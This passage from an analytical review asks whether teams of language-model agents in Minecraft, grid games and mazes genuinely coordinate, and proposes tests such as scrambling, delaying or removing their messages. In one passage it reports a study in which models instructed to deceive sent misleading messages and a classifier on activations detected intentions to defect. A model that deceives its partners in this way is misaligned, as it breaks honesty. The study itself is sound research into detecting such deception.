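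The program therefore sets the timing of a warning, and the model supplies only the diagnosis. The chefs also have a short planning chat before the clock starts, in which the prompt forbids them to talk as if they were already cooking. During play, a message can trigger a new call to the model that picks a chef's next target. That model reads the chat log but can choose a different target from the one the chat model has just promised.

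Eckhaus and colleagues let the language model decide when to send messages. One call chooses whether to send or wait, and if it chooses to send, a second call writes the text. But in a game with eight active players, the harness's prompt encourages an agent to talk if the agent has sent less than an eighth of the messages, and to listen if it has sent more. The agent averaged 4.3 messages in each round of discussion, against 4.5 for a human player. The prompt pushes the agent towards an equal share, which makes this close match less impressive.

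In the dragon run of Faldor and colleagues, the four players used Minecraft's own chat. A message reached every character immediately, but each agent read it only in the output of its next program. Half of the programs ran for more than 33.5 seconds, and the system had no counterpart to the interrupt flag. A call for help could therefore go unread for half a minute or longer while a teammate's program finished mining iron.

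Programs can also send messages, so teammates may receive a message some time after the agent wrote it. A false report can therefore be a programming error. In one case, a program written by the agent auratian announced a success that had not happened. The agent corrected the message two minutes later.

The players used notes for information that had to last. Each agent has a private memory and access to a shared one, and is instructed to save whatever it will still need after the harness condenses its text history. This let the team use the chat sparingly. It sent 229 messages in more than 27 hours, about one for every twelve programs.

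Y Combinator's 50 agents sent about 5,900 messages in three hours, roughly one per agent every minute and a half. In a common chat, each agent would have had to read 33 messages a minute, nearly all of which didn't concern it. Direct messages avoid this, but they leave everyone except the recipient uninformed. When Ines wrote to Lorcan to approve one cooked cod from the chest at the farm, no other agent could tell from the chat that the fish was taken.

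The agents used files on a shared machine to fill the gap. Ada kept a plan for the settlement with the coordinates of chests, crops and shelters, and Ines asked for a report of every delivery to the hungry, so that nobody would get the same ration twice. These files changed only when an agent edited them, whereas the observations in Li and colleagues' central memory were constantly refreshed. Ines put the warning "Reported values, not live" at the top of its list of colonists in need.

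## What would show that the coordination is genuine?

Agents can use a chat or a shared file to coordinate, but having both doesn't guarantee that they will. The evidence needed to show genuine coordination depends on what "genuine" means, and the word has at least three reasonable readings. Wren and Otto, the invented agents from the specimen prompt, can illustrate them.

In the weakest sense, coordination is *helpful adjustment*, where an agent changes what it does in response to a teammate and the change helps the task. Wren sees Otto digging for iron and goes to cut wood instead, so the team has both materials sooner. Neither agent needs to send a message. The change has to help, because otherwise agents that block each other's way to a furnace would also count as coordinating.

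A stronger reading is *coordination through messages*, where one agent's message causes another agent's choice. For example, Otto is underground, where Wren can't see it, and writes that it is mining iron. Wren reads this and cuts wood. If Wren would have cut wood anyway, the two have worked well side by side, but the chat contributed nothing.

The strongest reading of "genuine coordination" is *shared intention*. Wren and Otto each intend that they make the buckets together, and each treats the other's plan as a constraint on its own plan.

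### What a shared intention requires

People can make the same movements with or without a shared intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* entry discusses an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people scattered around a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. In a second version, they are dancers who make the same movements as part of a performance. The people running from the rain adjust to each other enough to avoid collisions, but only the dancers are doing something together. Searle concluded that the two groups differ in what they intend.

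Michael Bratman, another philosopher, gave an influential account of what such an intention involves. Bratman (1999), in *Shared Cooperative Activity*, an essay that first appeared in 1992, points out that two people might paint a house together without cooperating, perhaps because neither cares what the other is doing. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, summarizes what Bratman adds. For the two painters, the conditions are roughly these:

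- Each intends that the two of them paint the house, where "paint the house" doesn't already presuppose cooperation.
- Each intends that they do it through subplans that mesh, meaning that both plans can succeed together. A plan to paint the house green all over doesn't mesh with a plan to paint it purple all over.
- Each would help the other in at least some circumstances.
- All this is common knowledge between them: each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

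The painters must also respond to each other while they work. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) gives a counterexample in which two flatmates agree that one will vacuum before work and the other will mop in the evening, and each then does the job with no further interaction. Bratman calls this "prepackaged cooperation". The flatmates may have different reasons for cleaning, though, as when one wants a clean living room and the other hopes to find a lost earphone.

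The kitchen of Heo and colleagues is even more prepackaged. The researchers made the chefs' subplans mesh before the game began by giving each chef its cycle of work. If every chef follows its cycle, the team serves soup without any chef responding to another. Cooperation in Bratman's sense could be visible only when something goes wrong, for example when a chef notices that a teammate is stuck and takes over its work.

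Bratman deliberately considers only pairs in which neither has authority over the other, so his account doesn't directly cover a colony of 50 agents with a leader. Margaret Gilbert sets different conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people begin a shared activity by openly expressing their readiness to commit to it, and that none of them can then withdraw without the others' agreement. Language models easily produce expressions of readiness. In the dragon fight, Steve and Jeb both announced that they were ready with their bows. Treating themselves as bound afterwards would be the harder part of Gilbert's condition for them to meet.

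### The objection that a model only plays a teammate

One objection is that none of this can apply to a language model, because it only plays the part of a teammate. Yao (2026) makes a similar point in Bratman's terms in *Acting with AI*, a paper on legal liability, holding that current AI systems form no intentions about what "we" will do, have no commitments and can't take part in common knowledge. Their ability to adjust to feedback, break goals into steps and keep track of long conversations creates a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Yao is writing about people who work with AI systems, but the argument would apply at least as strongly to a team with no people in it. But Yao mostly asserts the point about intentions, citing only a 2004 paper in support.

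The objection may be correct about shared intention, but helpful adjustment and coordination through messages don't require shared intention. Suppose Wren cuts wood whenever Otto reports mining iron, and mines iron whenever Otto reports cutting wood. Otto's messages influence Wren's choices, whether Wren's model has intentions or only imitates a character who has them. An experimenter can check this by changing the messages and seeing whether Wren's choices change.

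Parts of Bratman's account can also be tested this way. An experimenter can make a teammate fail and see whether anyone helps, or change one agent's plan and see whether the others adapt theirs. An agent that never helps or adapts lacks even an imitation of a shared intention, but doing both doesn't prove that an agent has one, because it might only be playing the part of a teammate.

Examining a model's internal workings might eventually provide better evidence. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Google's Gemma-3-12B play a repeated game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Some copies had secret instructions to deceive. The researchers could not tell from these copies' private reasoning whether they intended to keep a promise to cooperate. A simple classifier identified this correctly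 every time from the model's activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to an answer. But the activations were from the moment when the model declared its choice, so the classifier may have detected only the choice itself. The result also concerns one player's intention to defect, so it doesn't show whether two agents can share an intention.

### Ruling out extra hands

Researchers need to know what the agents would achieve without adjusting before they can tell whether a team adjusts. A *solo baseline* is the result of one agent doing the same task alone. If that agent does just as well, the team's success is no evidence of teamwork.

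A *headcount baseline* is the result to expect from the same number of agents working side by side without adjusting to each other. The calculation depends on the task. Damage from arrows adds up, so twice as many archers should kill a monster in about half the time. But if agents making one suit of armour ignored each other, each might start on the whole suit, and the team would then finish when its fastest member did. Three agents would have to split the work almost perfectly to finish in a third of the time, which would itself be good coordination.

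To measure what agents produce without coordinating, researchers can put the same number of agents into the same world, tell them nothing about each other and count their combined output. This is safer than calculating that output, and it also captures the effects of crowding, which a calculation ignores. Researchers can also search the record of a team's actions for statistical dependence, for instance with measures of synergy, the information about an outcome that several agents' actions carry together but none carries alone.

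### Signalling and listening

Tests of the chat also need to distinguish *positive signalling*, in which an agent's messages reflect what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, in which messages change what the receiver does. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) draw this distinction in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent that announces an attack and then attacks shows positive signalling, but the message may not have changed what its teammates did.

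*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of listening. Three trained agents hunt prey on a small grid. One agent finds the prey and broadcasts a message, and on the next step a teammate turns round and heads for the prey. That teammate is blind by design, so the message is the obvious explanation for the turn.

It might seem that agents would have no reason to signal unless somebody listened. Lowe and colleagues showed that signalling can arise anyway. They trained pairs of small neural networks on simple games. In each round, both agents saw a new table of payoffs, each sent one symbol, and then both chose an action at the same time. The researchers measured signalling by the *mutual information* between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

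```
signalling = sum over all m and a of  p(a, m) × log[ p(a, m) / (p(a) × p(m)) ]
```

Here p(a, m) is how often action a and message m occur together, while p(a) and p(m) are how often each occurs overall. If messages are unrelated to actions, p(a, m) equals p(a) × p(m), so the logarithm and the total are both zero. The better messages predict actions, the higher the total.

In games with two actions per player, the agents scored 0.20, compared with about 0.001 for random messages, so they appeared to be communicating. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents in the same way but replaced every message with a random symbol before it reached the other player. The other player couldn't use the original messages, yet the score was still 0.20 and the agents earned almost exactly the same reward.

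This happened because the same layers of the network produced both the action and the message, so information about the action leaked into the message. When Lowe and colleagues gave the two outputs separate networks, the score fell to 0.03. They also tested listening directly by holding a player's situation fixed, changing the message it received and recording whether its choice changed. In 89% of the games with two actions, and in nearly all the larger games, the message made practically no difference.

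Lowe and colleagues suspect that the same thing could happen wherever actions and messages come from shared layers, as they do when one language model writes both for an agent. So when Notch announces an attack on the crystals and then attacks, this may show only that the same model produced the message and the action from nearly the same prompt.

Researchers have since applied both ideas to language models. Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured signalling as how much a message revealed about its sender's next choice, beyond what the players' previous moves revealed. The maximum is one bit, because players chose between two options. Messages from players told to be benevolent carried 0.50 bits, those from players with no special instructions 0.49, and those from deceivers 0.02. To measure how messages affected the game, they compared it with a version that had none. After both sides had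 defected, players with no special instructions returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. The silent version also told players that they could not communicate with their opponent, which may itself have made them more suspicious.

*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tests whether agents in games respond to the numbers they send each other. In one comparison, receivers' decisions were associated with the numbers other agents wrote in 28 of 117 combinations of model, game and personality. When the researchers substituted random numbers, they found an association in only 3 of 53, about what chance would produce. This suggests that the receivers did use the messages. But sender and receiver may also both be reacting to the same earlier rounds, which would link their behaviour even if the receiver ignored the numbers. The comparison with random numbers can't rule this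 out, because random numbers don't reflect those rounds. A cleaner test would be to change one message and keep everything else the same.

### Removing and changing the messages

The obvious way to test whether a team needs its chat is to switch it off, as Tessera and colleagues did in ALEM. If the team does just as well without it, the messages were unnecessary. If the team does worse, the drop could have several causes besides lost coordination.

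Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so a trained team may fail when its messages are removed, even if those messages were never useful. They recommend training separate teams with and without a communication channel. Prompted language models get no such training, but a similar problem can arise if the prompt still tells an agent to follow a team plan that never arrives.

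Switching off the chat can also remove some of the reasoning, because a model works through its situation in words when it writes a message and may reconsider its decision when it reads one. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of reconsidering from the effect of the message with a control in which an agent gets a second look at its answer but no message. The study tested Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B on medical exam questions. When an agent had the wrong answer and its partner had the right one, the agent switched to the right answer 7% of the time after a second look alone and 80% of the time after reading its partner's full reasoning.

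The messages also led the agent to abandon correct answers. When the agent was right and its partner wrong, the agent kept the right answer 98% of the time without a message and 42% with one. Estimated accuracy over all the questions barely changed, from 70.3% without messages to 70.9% with them. The agents clearly listened, but they followed bad advice nearly as readily as good advice. Listening is necessary for coordination through messages but doesn't guarantee that the team benefits.

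Scrambling the messages is more informative than removing them. The harness still delivers a message of the usual kind and length, but takes it from another game or moment. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, ran this test on pairs of language models that exchange internal numerical states instead of text. On a set of mathematics problems, messages raised Qwen3-4B's score by 15 percentage points. Messages about a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points came from content about the problem at hand. To check whether a second agent was needed, they also tried a message that the receiver had produced itself with the same amount of computing.

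The same test would suit the dragon fight. The agents mostly remind each other to destroy the crystals first and leave the minor monsters alone, which is good advice in any dragon fight. If Steve fought just as well with the chat from a different fight, the messages would be serving as general strategy advice.

One test is to delay messages without changing their content. Advice to use bows is just as useful a minute later, but a claim to a particular crystal may be useless by then. If a team does equally well with a one-minute delay, it isn't using chat to time its actions, though it may still be using chat to agree on a plan.

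Researchers can swap two agents' names everywhere, in prompts, messages and commands. The team should play as before, and any change would mean that the names themselves influence the model. This could happen in Minecraft, because Notch is the nickname of the game's creator, and a model might defer to an agent with that name. Researchers can also swap the names only on messages, so that Notch's claim to a crystal appears to come from Steve. A team that keeps track of who is doing what should then play worse.

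| Test | What the researcher changes | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Solo baseline | one agent does the whole task | a single agent would have done as well |
| Headcount baseline | the agents don't adjust to each other | extra hands account for the gain |
| Removing the chat | no messages arrive | the team would have done as well in silence |
| Scrambling messages | messages come from another game or moment | any plausible message would have helped |
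| Delaying messages | the same messages arrive late | only general advice mattered, not timing |
| Swapping names | senders' names no longer match | it made no difference who wrote what |

### Applying the tests to the Minecraft teams

Li and colleagues ran a solo baseline for eight tasks in which agents collect or craft a set of items, with ten trials for each team size. The table gives average times in minutes. The last two columns are estimates of how long three agents would take, calculated from the solo results. One assumes that each agent does the whole task alone and the fastest time counts. The other assumes that they split the work perfectly.

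| Task | One agent | Three agents | Fastest of three working alone | Perfect split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron tools | 8.5 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Diamond armour | 28.3 | 13.7 | 23.1 | 9.4 |
| Redstone devices | 13.1 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| Navigation kit | 39.4 | 25.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Transport system | 37.8 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 12.6 |
| Food supplies | 8.0 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Building materials | 22.6 | 15.8 | 16.3 | 7.5 |
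| Storage system | 16.7 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 5.6 |

The "fastest of three" column gives the solo average minus 0.85 standard deviations, which is the average fastest time in three runs if times follow a bell curve. These estimates are probably too low. Each trial took place in a new random world, and some of the variation between solo runs must come from some worlds being easier than others. Three agents in one world would all face the same difficulty, so their fastest time would be closer to the solo average.

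Diamond armour is the only clear case in which the team did better than three agents each working alone. The team took 13.7 minutes against an estimated 23.1, so the agents must have pooled their work to some extent. The times alone don't show whether they divided the pieces in the chat, saw from the shared progress information which pieces were finished, or happened to start on different ones.

For iron tools, food, redstone devices, building materials and storage, the team takes about as long as the estimate for agents working alone, or longer. The iron-tool result is also too variable to distinguish from no improvement. Even the food task can't be split perfectly, though it seems easy to divide because it requires one piece each of beef, chicken and pork. If each agent hunts one animal, the team still has to wait for whoever takes longest.

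The boss fights have no solo baseline, because the smallest team had three agents. The results against the Ender Dragon, over 12 fights per team size, were:

| Agents | Fights won | Average damage to the dragon | Minutes per win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 20.4% | none |
| 5 | 41.7% | 75.4% | 6.5 |
| 10 | 91.7% | 98.2% | 5.2 |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 2.9 |

With five agents instead of three, the team has two-thirds more archers but does almost four times the damage. Teamwork could explain this, but the damage could also rise this much without it, because members of a larger team survive longer.

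As a rough model, suppose the dragon kills one agent per minute regardless of the team's size. Three agents then shoot for 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 agent-minutes, five agents for 15 and ten for 55. If three agents do 20.4% damage, five should do 2.5 times as much, or 51%, and ten should do almost enough to kill the dragon twice. The real teams of five did better than 51%, but results varied so much between fights that the difference could be chance. The healing crystals would make the jump steeper, because they heal nearly all the damage until a team is strong enough to destroy them. A team could therefore go from always losing to almost always winning just by adding archers.

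The times also show no advantage beyond headcount. Ten agents took an average of 5.2 minutes to win, so twenty should take 2.6 if only headcount mattered, and they took 2.9. The difference is well within the variation between fights. Li and colleagues timed only the fights that a team won, so the five-agent average of 6.5 minutes comes from just five fights. That average may make the small team look faster than it was, because its seven defeats might have been slow wins if the agents had survived.

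Adding agents helped even less against the other two bosses. Teams of five and ten agents both took 1.2 minutes to beat the Elder Guardian, an underwater monster. Against the Wither, which becomes immune to arrows at half health, three agents won 41.7% of their fights and ten won all of them, but the average winning time fell only from 1.8 minutes to 1.4.

How well each agent perceives the game also affects how often a team wins. Teams of ten beat the dragon in 91.7% of fights when Li and colleagues gave the agents written descriptions, but in only 50% when they used images and a version of the model that can read them. The image-reading agents responded more slowly and were slightly less accurate about their surroundings.

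### What the ablations removed

An *ablation* reruns an experiment with one component removed. Li and colleagues ablated three components, but none of the comparisons isolates the effect of the agents' conversation.

Without the automatic chaining of routines, a lone agent couldn't even make a stone tool, and teams made no meaningful progress on the eight collecting tasks. But the chaining is ordinary code that works the same way for one agent as for ten.

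Li and colleagues also made agents alternate between planning and acting, and teams then did worse against the bosses. In battles between two teams, the one that could plan while acting had a clear advantage. They credit the interrupt flag, which lets agents change targets, heal in time and communicate more efficiently. Faster reactions would also help a fighter with no teammates, so these battles don't separate better teamwork from better individual fighting.

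The closest they came to testing communication was to disable the central memory, which also made teams perform worse. But this removed the chat, shared observations, action history and information about the team's progress all at once, leaving each agent with only its own observations.

The progress information makes the result especially hard to interpret, because the sample observations of individual agents include neither the dragon's health nor the crystal count. Without these figures, an agent may keep looking for crystals that are already gone or attack the dragon while it can still heal. Those mistakes would hurt the team even if no agent had ever paid attention to a teammate's message.

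Li and colleagues never removed or changed the identity information, so they have no teams without it for comparison. Their experiments show that the whole system works and that the central memory contributes to it, but they don't show that the names or the agents' conversation contribute. To test the conversation, they could have run teams that still received the crystal count and the dragon's health but none of each other's messages. To test the names, they could have kept the messages the same and swapped the sender names.

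## Does talking make the team better?

Tessera and colleagues removed the chat from ALEM, the tile-based survival game for teams of three, and kept everything else the same. Li and colleagues did not run this comparison with their dragon-fighting agents. The ALEM teams coordinated much less without chat, but most of the teams that had it also coordinated badly. Other experiments have found that talking can use up a team's time or commit it to a bad plan.

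### How ALEM scores joint work

Each new ALEM world attaches joint requirements at random to some of its trees, ores, building sites and monsters, so agents can't rely on a memorised routine. The requirements take three forms:

- A strict simultaneous task yields nothing unless two or three agents act on the target in the same turn.
- A lenient simultaneous task also works for one agent but pays a bonus if several act together.
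- In a handover, one agent starts the job and a teammate must finish it before a deadline.

The difficulty setting for joint tasks rises from 0.3 on Easy to 0.6 on Medium and 0.9 on Hard. The number of joint tasks stays the same, but from Easy to Hard the longest handover deadline shrinks from 17 turns to 6, and a lone agent's chance of failing at a lenient task rises from 30% to 90%.

The game rewards 93 achievements, each counted once per episode no matter how many agents reach it. The coordination score is the percentage a team earns of the 159 points available for joint work, and the base score is the percentage it earns of the 217 points available for all other achievements. On Hard, teams of three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 17.5% for coordination (about 28 points) and 13.8% for base tasks (about 30 points).

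### Switching off the chat

Tessera and colleagues tested their best closed model, Gemini, and their best open model, Gemma-4-31B, on Hard, removing one part of the harness at a time. They switched reasoning off for Gemma but could only turn it down for Gemini.

| Team | Score | Full harness | No chat | No private notes | Less or no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | coordination | 17.5% | 5.3% | 13.1% | 9.7% |
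| Gemini 3.1 Pro | base | 13.8% | 11.6% | 13.6% | 10.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | coordination | 8.8% | 3.8% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | base | 7.3% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 4.6% |

Without chat, Gemini's coordination score fell by 70% and Gemma's by 57%. Their base scores changed much less, and one rose while the other fell. If removing chat had simply confused the agents or made them worse players, both coordination and base scores should have dropped, as they did when the agents had less reasoning.

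Losing the chat probably hurt the agents because they missed what their teammates would have told them. It is less likely that they lacked a place to think in writing, since they kept their reasoning and private notes. Tessera and colleagues did not try scrambled messages, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit came from specific arrangements and how much from general reminders to work together. The reminders probably added little, since the prompt already explained joint tasks and pointed out any nearby.

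The silent teams still earned some coordination reward. Each agent's observation lists its teammates' positions and health, which may be enough for the agent to join a teammate already standing at a marked tree.

### What the agents told each other

To find out what the messages were for, Tessera and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, label 7,167 messages, notes and reasoning traces without telling it which model had written them. A message could have several labels.

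| Share of messages that | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| propose or accept a joint target | 39.1% | 30.6% |
| assign an action to a teammate | 41.1% | 31.1% |
| coordinate timing | 35.7% | 21.7% |

For a simultaneous task, an agent needs to know the target, who stands where, and when to act. The better team also wrote more about these things, especially timing. But Gemini is the stronger model in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that its messages are why its team did better. The labels also come from a single model, Gemini 3 Flash. It mostly gave the same labels when it labelled a tenth of the texts twice, but nobody compared its labels with a person's.

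The agents discussed little and mostly announced what they were doing or told others what to do. Fewer than 2% of either model's messages contained a question, and about 5% or 6% contained an acknowledgement such as "got it".

One early Gemini message contains a complete plan for a tree that requires three agents. The sender takes the west side, sends one agent to the north and another to the south, and tells everyone to wait until all are ready. Tessera and colleagues attribute the message to Agent 0, but the sender assigns "Agent 0" to the north side and gives Agent 1 no place. Either the paper mislabels the sender or the model mixed up the agents' names.

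### Most teams that talk still coordinate badly

All 13 models had the chat by default, but most benefited little from it. The table gives scores on Hard for some of the teams and for four comparisons.

| Team | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 5.9% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
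| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Average of all 13 models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Scripted team that sees the whole game | 7.3% | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| Three people | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.4 earned a smaller share of the coordination reward with chat than Gemini did without it, so a capable model that can talk to its teammates doesn't necessarily coordinate well with them.

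The language-model teams' average total score also stayed at about 6% on Easy, Medium and Hard, while the trained agents' score fell from 21.4% on Easy to 15.3% on Hard. Tessera and colleagues conclude that most language-model teams coordinate too unreliably for the difficulty setting to matter much, because they rarely complete the joint tasks even when the deadlines are generous. The teams did better on handovers than on strict simultaneous tasks, where Gemini earned 18% of the available reward across the three difficulties and the next-best models earned 9%.

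Nobody in the table came close to 100%, so a score of 17.5% is better than it sounds. The human team consisted of three of the paper's authors, who shared a keyboard, could talk freely and played a single session on Hard, so their result is only a rough guide. Their coordination score was barely higher than Gemini's, but they reached it in 455 turns and stopped with everyone alive, while Gemini's episodes averaged about 1,140 turns. On Easy, the people scored 28.3% for coordination and the scripted team 36.5%, against Gemini's 18.0%, so there is clearly room for improvement.

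Gemma-4-31B also scored lower in a team than alone. In Tessera and colleagues' solo baseline, it earned 12.8% of the base reward. Three copies earned 11.4% in a version without roles or joint tasks, and 7.3% in the full game on Hard. Three agents might be expected to beat one even if they ignored each other, because any agent's achievement counts for the team. Some of the drop comes from the game, which makes some resources harder to get alone. Some probably comes from joint tasks taking up the agents' attention, since the rules and in-game notes about these tasks raised Gemma's coordination score but lowered its base score from 10.1% to 7.3%.

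The results cover one game, and the newest models tested date from early 2026. A successor to Gemini 3.1 Pro has since come out, and Faldor and colleagues used it for their dragon team. Tessera and colleagues did not test Anthropic's Claude models, leaving them for later work.

### Teams of different models

Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed teams on Hard, each combining three different language models. They compared each team with the average of its three models when each model played with copies of itself. All six mixed teams coordinated worse than that average, by 3.3 percentage points overall, but five of the six did better on base tasks.

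The last column below adds a second comparison, the score of the model that did worst when teamed with copies of itself. The mixed-team scores are calculated from the published differences.

| Warrior, forager, miner | Mixed team's coordination | Average of teams of copies | Worst team of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, Gemma-4-26B, Gemma-4-31B | 5.9% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B | 7.3% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
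| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-27B | 7.4% | 9.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-27B | 3.7% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma-4-26B, Gemma-4-31B | 5.0% | 11.9% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B, Gemma-4-31B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.6% | 11.9% | 8.8% |

Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may have trouble aligning how they communicate and plan. A simpler possibility is that a joint task fails whenever one participant fails, so a weak member pulls a team below the average of its models. This could explain the first three rows, where the mixed team still did better than a team made up only of copies of its weakest model. It doesn't explain the fifth row, where the mixed team scored well below even the worst of the three single-model teams.

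The last two rows contain the same models in different roles. Moving Gemini from warrior to miner raised the score from 5.0% to 8.6%, so the role each model plays matters as well as which models are on the team. These are early results, based on five combinations of models and mostly ten episodes per team.

### When each agent knows only part of the plan

In ALEM every agent knows the rules, and the agents use chat mostly to settle who acts when. White and colleagues designed MineCollab, a set of Minecraft tasks on their MINDcraft platform, so that agents also have to tell each other facts. In the crafting tasks, one agent may hold the books and another the planks for a bookshelf, and the harness sometimes hides the recipe from one of them. In the cooking tasks, the agents have to make every dish on a list. In a variant called "Hell's Kitchen", an agent may have to bake a cake when only its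 teammate has the recipe. In the construction tasks, each agent has only some of the materials for a building.

The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 47% of crafting tasks and 64% of cooking tasks, and its buildings matched 36% of the blueprint on average. When the researchers removed communication from teams running on Llama 3.3 70B, success at crafting dropped from 36% to zero. That is the largest effect of any chat ablation described here, but it is largely a result of the task design, since an agent has little chance of making a bookshelf if it can't find out who has the planks or what the recipe is.

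How much agents lose when they must explain a detailed plan is less clear than the paper's summaries suggest. Its main text reports a drop of over 15% for all models, while its abstract and a later version, *Blocks, Bots, and Bottlenecks*, give 15% as the maximum. The results tables support neither:

| Model | Crafting, plan open to all | Crafting, plan partly hidden | Cooking, nobody lacks a recipe | Cooking, both agents lack one |
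|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 27% | 58% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 73% | 92% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 36% | 50% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 43% | 45% | 42% | 0% |

The changes range from a loss of 42 percentage points to a gain of 25. Across the four models, success fell by an average of about 5 points in crafting and 15 in cooking. Each figure comes from very few tasks. Judging by the percentages, the last column covers only six, so GPT-4o's 83% means five successes out of six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell in both settings, which fits the researchers' conclusion, but GPT-4o's result in cooking contradicts it.

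As teams grew from two agents to five, success at crafting and cooking fell from as much as 90% to under 30%, although no agent had more to do. MINDcraft allows conversations only between two agents at a time. A team of five has ten possible pairs instead of one, and information that reaches one teammate may never reach the others.

White and colleagues describe a cake that failed for this reason. Andy believed Jill was collecting the sugar cane, but Bob had picked it up. Andy asked Jill for it, Jill replied that Andy had it, and Andy went looking for more in a world that had none left. In another case, Jill knew a compass takes four iron ingots, but Andy didn't work this out from her messages and tried to make the compass with two.

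All these agents also had to navigate Minecraft, which makes it hard to separate bad communication from bad play. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, removed the game almost entirely. Their task is a maze of six by six squares, drawn in text, and the agents only have to agree on a path. They tested 32 models in three ways:

1. One agent sees the whole maze.
2. One agent sees two copies of the maze, each with about half the squares hidden.
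3. Two copies of the same model each see one of the incomplete mazes and must agree on every move.

Comparing the second and third tests best shows the effect of conversation, because both provide the same information and only the third adds talking. Half the models solved nearly every maze when they could see all of it. About a third did noticeably worse when given two half-hidden copies. Almost all did worse in pairs, and some that were good alone did very badly. Davidson and colleagues checked whether the pairs did worse because they ran out of turns, and judged this unlikely.

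Agents can misunderstand each other even when they are copies of the same model. In one exchange between two copies of xAI's Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as row, then column, without saying so, and the second read them as column, then row. Neither noticed, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in both systems.

The stronger pairs prevented such mistakes from the start. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, stating where the path began and asking for the missing squares. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini explained what the symbols meant but proposed no way of naming positions. Across many conversations, pairs that established more of this common ground also did better. Davidson and colleagues also let a strong model write the first few messages and then replaced it with a weaker one. This closed much of the gap, which suggests that the weaker models could follow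 a good convention even though they didn't set one up themselves.

### The cost of talk

*Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TickingCollabBench, a benchmark in which delay makes a team fail, whereas agents in a maze can talk for as long as they need. It has 634 variants of three tasks: building a shelter before a disaster such as a lava flood arrives, mining blocks that soon disappear, and fighting a boss monster that keeps summoning helpers. The agents differ in speed, eyesight, tools or weapons, so they need to divide the work sensibly.

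The researchers compared two ways of doing so. In one, a central agent collects everybody's observations and gives out orders. In the other, the agents send each other proposals, wait for replies and then act. They ran each version both with the game paused while the model worked and in real time. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were:

| Task | Central, paused | Negotiated, paused | Central, real time | Negotiated, real time | Scripted planner with full information |
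|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 42% | 24% | 15% | 2% | 91% |
| Vanishing blocks | 62% | 54% | 5% | 0% | 80% |
| Boss fight | 28% | 40% | 6% | 3% | 59% |

In real time, nearly every team that negotiated failed. Each call to the model took about 20 seconds, so one proposal and one reply took about 40 seconds. The shortest-lived blocks disappeared after 33 seconds on average, and the boss's helpers could kill the whole team in about 25 seconds. Central teams had the same delay per call but needed fewer calls.

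Even with the game paused, the teams fell well short of the scripted planner, so speed wasn't the only problem. Negotiation did worse than central planning in two of the three tasks but better in the boss fight. However, the central agent also saw what every teammate saw, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of talking. Yi and colleagues also found that the number of messages and model calls rose rapidly with team size. A faster model would shorten each call, but agents would still spend time on messages that they could have spent on the task.

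Many messages may be unnecessary. When a Minecraft agent runs out of planks, it can ask its teammates for some or make more from a log it is already carrying. *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that makes this choice.

Their system divides an agent's information into a private execution state and a public coordination state. The private state contains what the agent needs for its own work: its inventory, current job, position, any obstacle, and recent actions whose results the game has confirmed. The public state contains only messages that could change what a teammate does, such as a request for materials, an offer, or a reply that the item isn't available. The channel between the two states is normally closed. When the agent gets stuck, the harness decides in up to three steps whether to open it.

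Simple rules settle the obvious cases. For the rest, the harness calculates a score from five ratings, each between 0 and 3:

```
S = wC × C + wR × R + wI × I − wL × L − wH × H
```

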